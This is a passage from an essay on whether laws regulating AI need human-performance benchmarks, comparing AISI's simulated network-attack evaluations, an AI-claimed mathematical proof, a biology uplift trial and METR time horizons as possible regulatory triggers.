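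AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version finished the attack in 6 out of 10 attempts.

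AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model reached the database three times, and that result would be the same if the true figure were 5 hours or 50.

Steps are a poor unit for other purposes, because some are much harder than others. We can't say a model that completes 22 steps is 38 per cent more capable than one that completes 16, or compare a step in this network with one in another. This is partly why AISI also calculates time horizons for a separate set of shorter cyber tasks. It considers human times a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives, although it timed experts on only a little over a third of those tasks.

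A low count can also be misleading. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the industrial part. The later version finished the simulation in 3 out of 10 attempts.

The test's most important limitation is that it doesn't show whether a security team could have stopped the model. AISI gave the model access to a small, poorly protected network that nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The test shows only that the model could attack a network under those conditions. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. The model would then face people or their security software as opponents, and there would be no need to compare it with a human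 attacker.

### Solving open problems

Mathematical results are another kind of evidence that doesn't need a human score. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if removing a single link from a network never separates points that were connected, we can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In a triangle, for example, we can use the loop around its three sides twice.

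A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how people would have done, but a test still refers to people when it uses an "open" problem, which is one that nobody has solved. The lack of a known solution is evidence that the problem is difficult, and it makes it unlikely that the model copied a finished answer from its training data.

Success of this kind is hard to turn into a measurement. We would need to know how many other problems the model failed to solve and how much help it had. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model has contributed to solving long-standing problems, which leaves open how much of the work people did. A regulator also can't test the next model on the same problem, because it has already been solved. A proof about loops in a network is also only indirect evidence of an ability to do harm.

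### People with and without the model

An uplift trial measures how much a tool helps its users. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the tool, then compare the two groups' results. The same method would work for a microscope or a textbook.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use language models, while the other could use only the internet. In the first group, 5.2 per cent completed the main series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the second. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people in the first group and five in the second.

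The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped people finish the whole series. But with so few successes, it couldn't rule out a moderate benefit or disadvantage. It also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

According to the paper, leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. That comparison alone might have led someone to expect the novices to benefit greatly. But written tests don't measure hands-on skills or whether beginners can get useful answers from a model and apply them. If the fear is that AI could help an untrained person make a weapon, the trial is more relevant than any contest between a model and an expert, even though researchers can test only safer tasks that need similar skills.

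### What a trigger needs from people

| Measure | What people supply | Does a trigger need it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A unit, and a pass mark on some tasks | Only if the law states its limit in human hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A pass mark, and a way of choosing the games | Only if the law is about matching people |
| AGI as human mental abilities | A theory and a pass mark | Only if the law is about resembling people |
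| Simulated network attack | Nothing in the count of steps | No |
| Open mathematical problems | Evidence that the problem is hard | No, but the measure makes a poor trigger anyway |
| Uplift trial | Users and a control group | Yes, but not as rivals to the model |

Every trigger needs a threshold, but it needn't be based on human performance. A law could require extra security for any model that completes an entire specified simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. On AISI's first results, that would have covered Claude Mythos Preview but not Claude Opus 4.6. Legislators would have to justify the choice of network by showing that it resembles networks criminals could attack, which doesn't require measuring human attackers.

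A limit in human hours would be harder to apply. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below a 24-hour limit under METR's usual rule on cheating, but above it under either of the other two rules. The model would be above an eight-hour limit under the usual rule, but the confidence interval starts at five hours.

METR sometimes compares one model's time horizon with another's instead of relying on the absolute number of hours. Before it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was examining. It then took that model's horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes as a sign that the improvement was small. An ability score without human times might have worked as well for this comparison.

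None of these triggers needs a theory of how the machine works, unless the law is meant to cover machines that resemble people. An uplift trial is slow because it needs human participants. The biology results appeared in February 2026, when the models in the trial were already more than half a year old. A regulator could instead use occasional trials to check a quicker test. If novices did better with models that passed the quick test than with models that failed it, the regulator would have good reason to use that test as the trigger.
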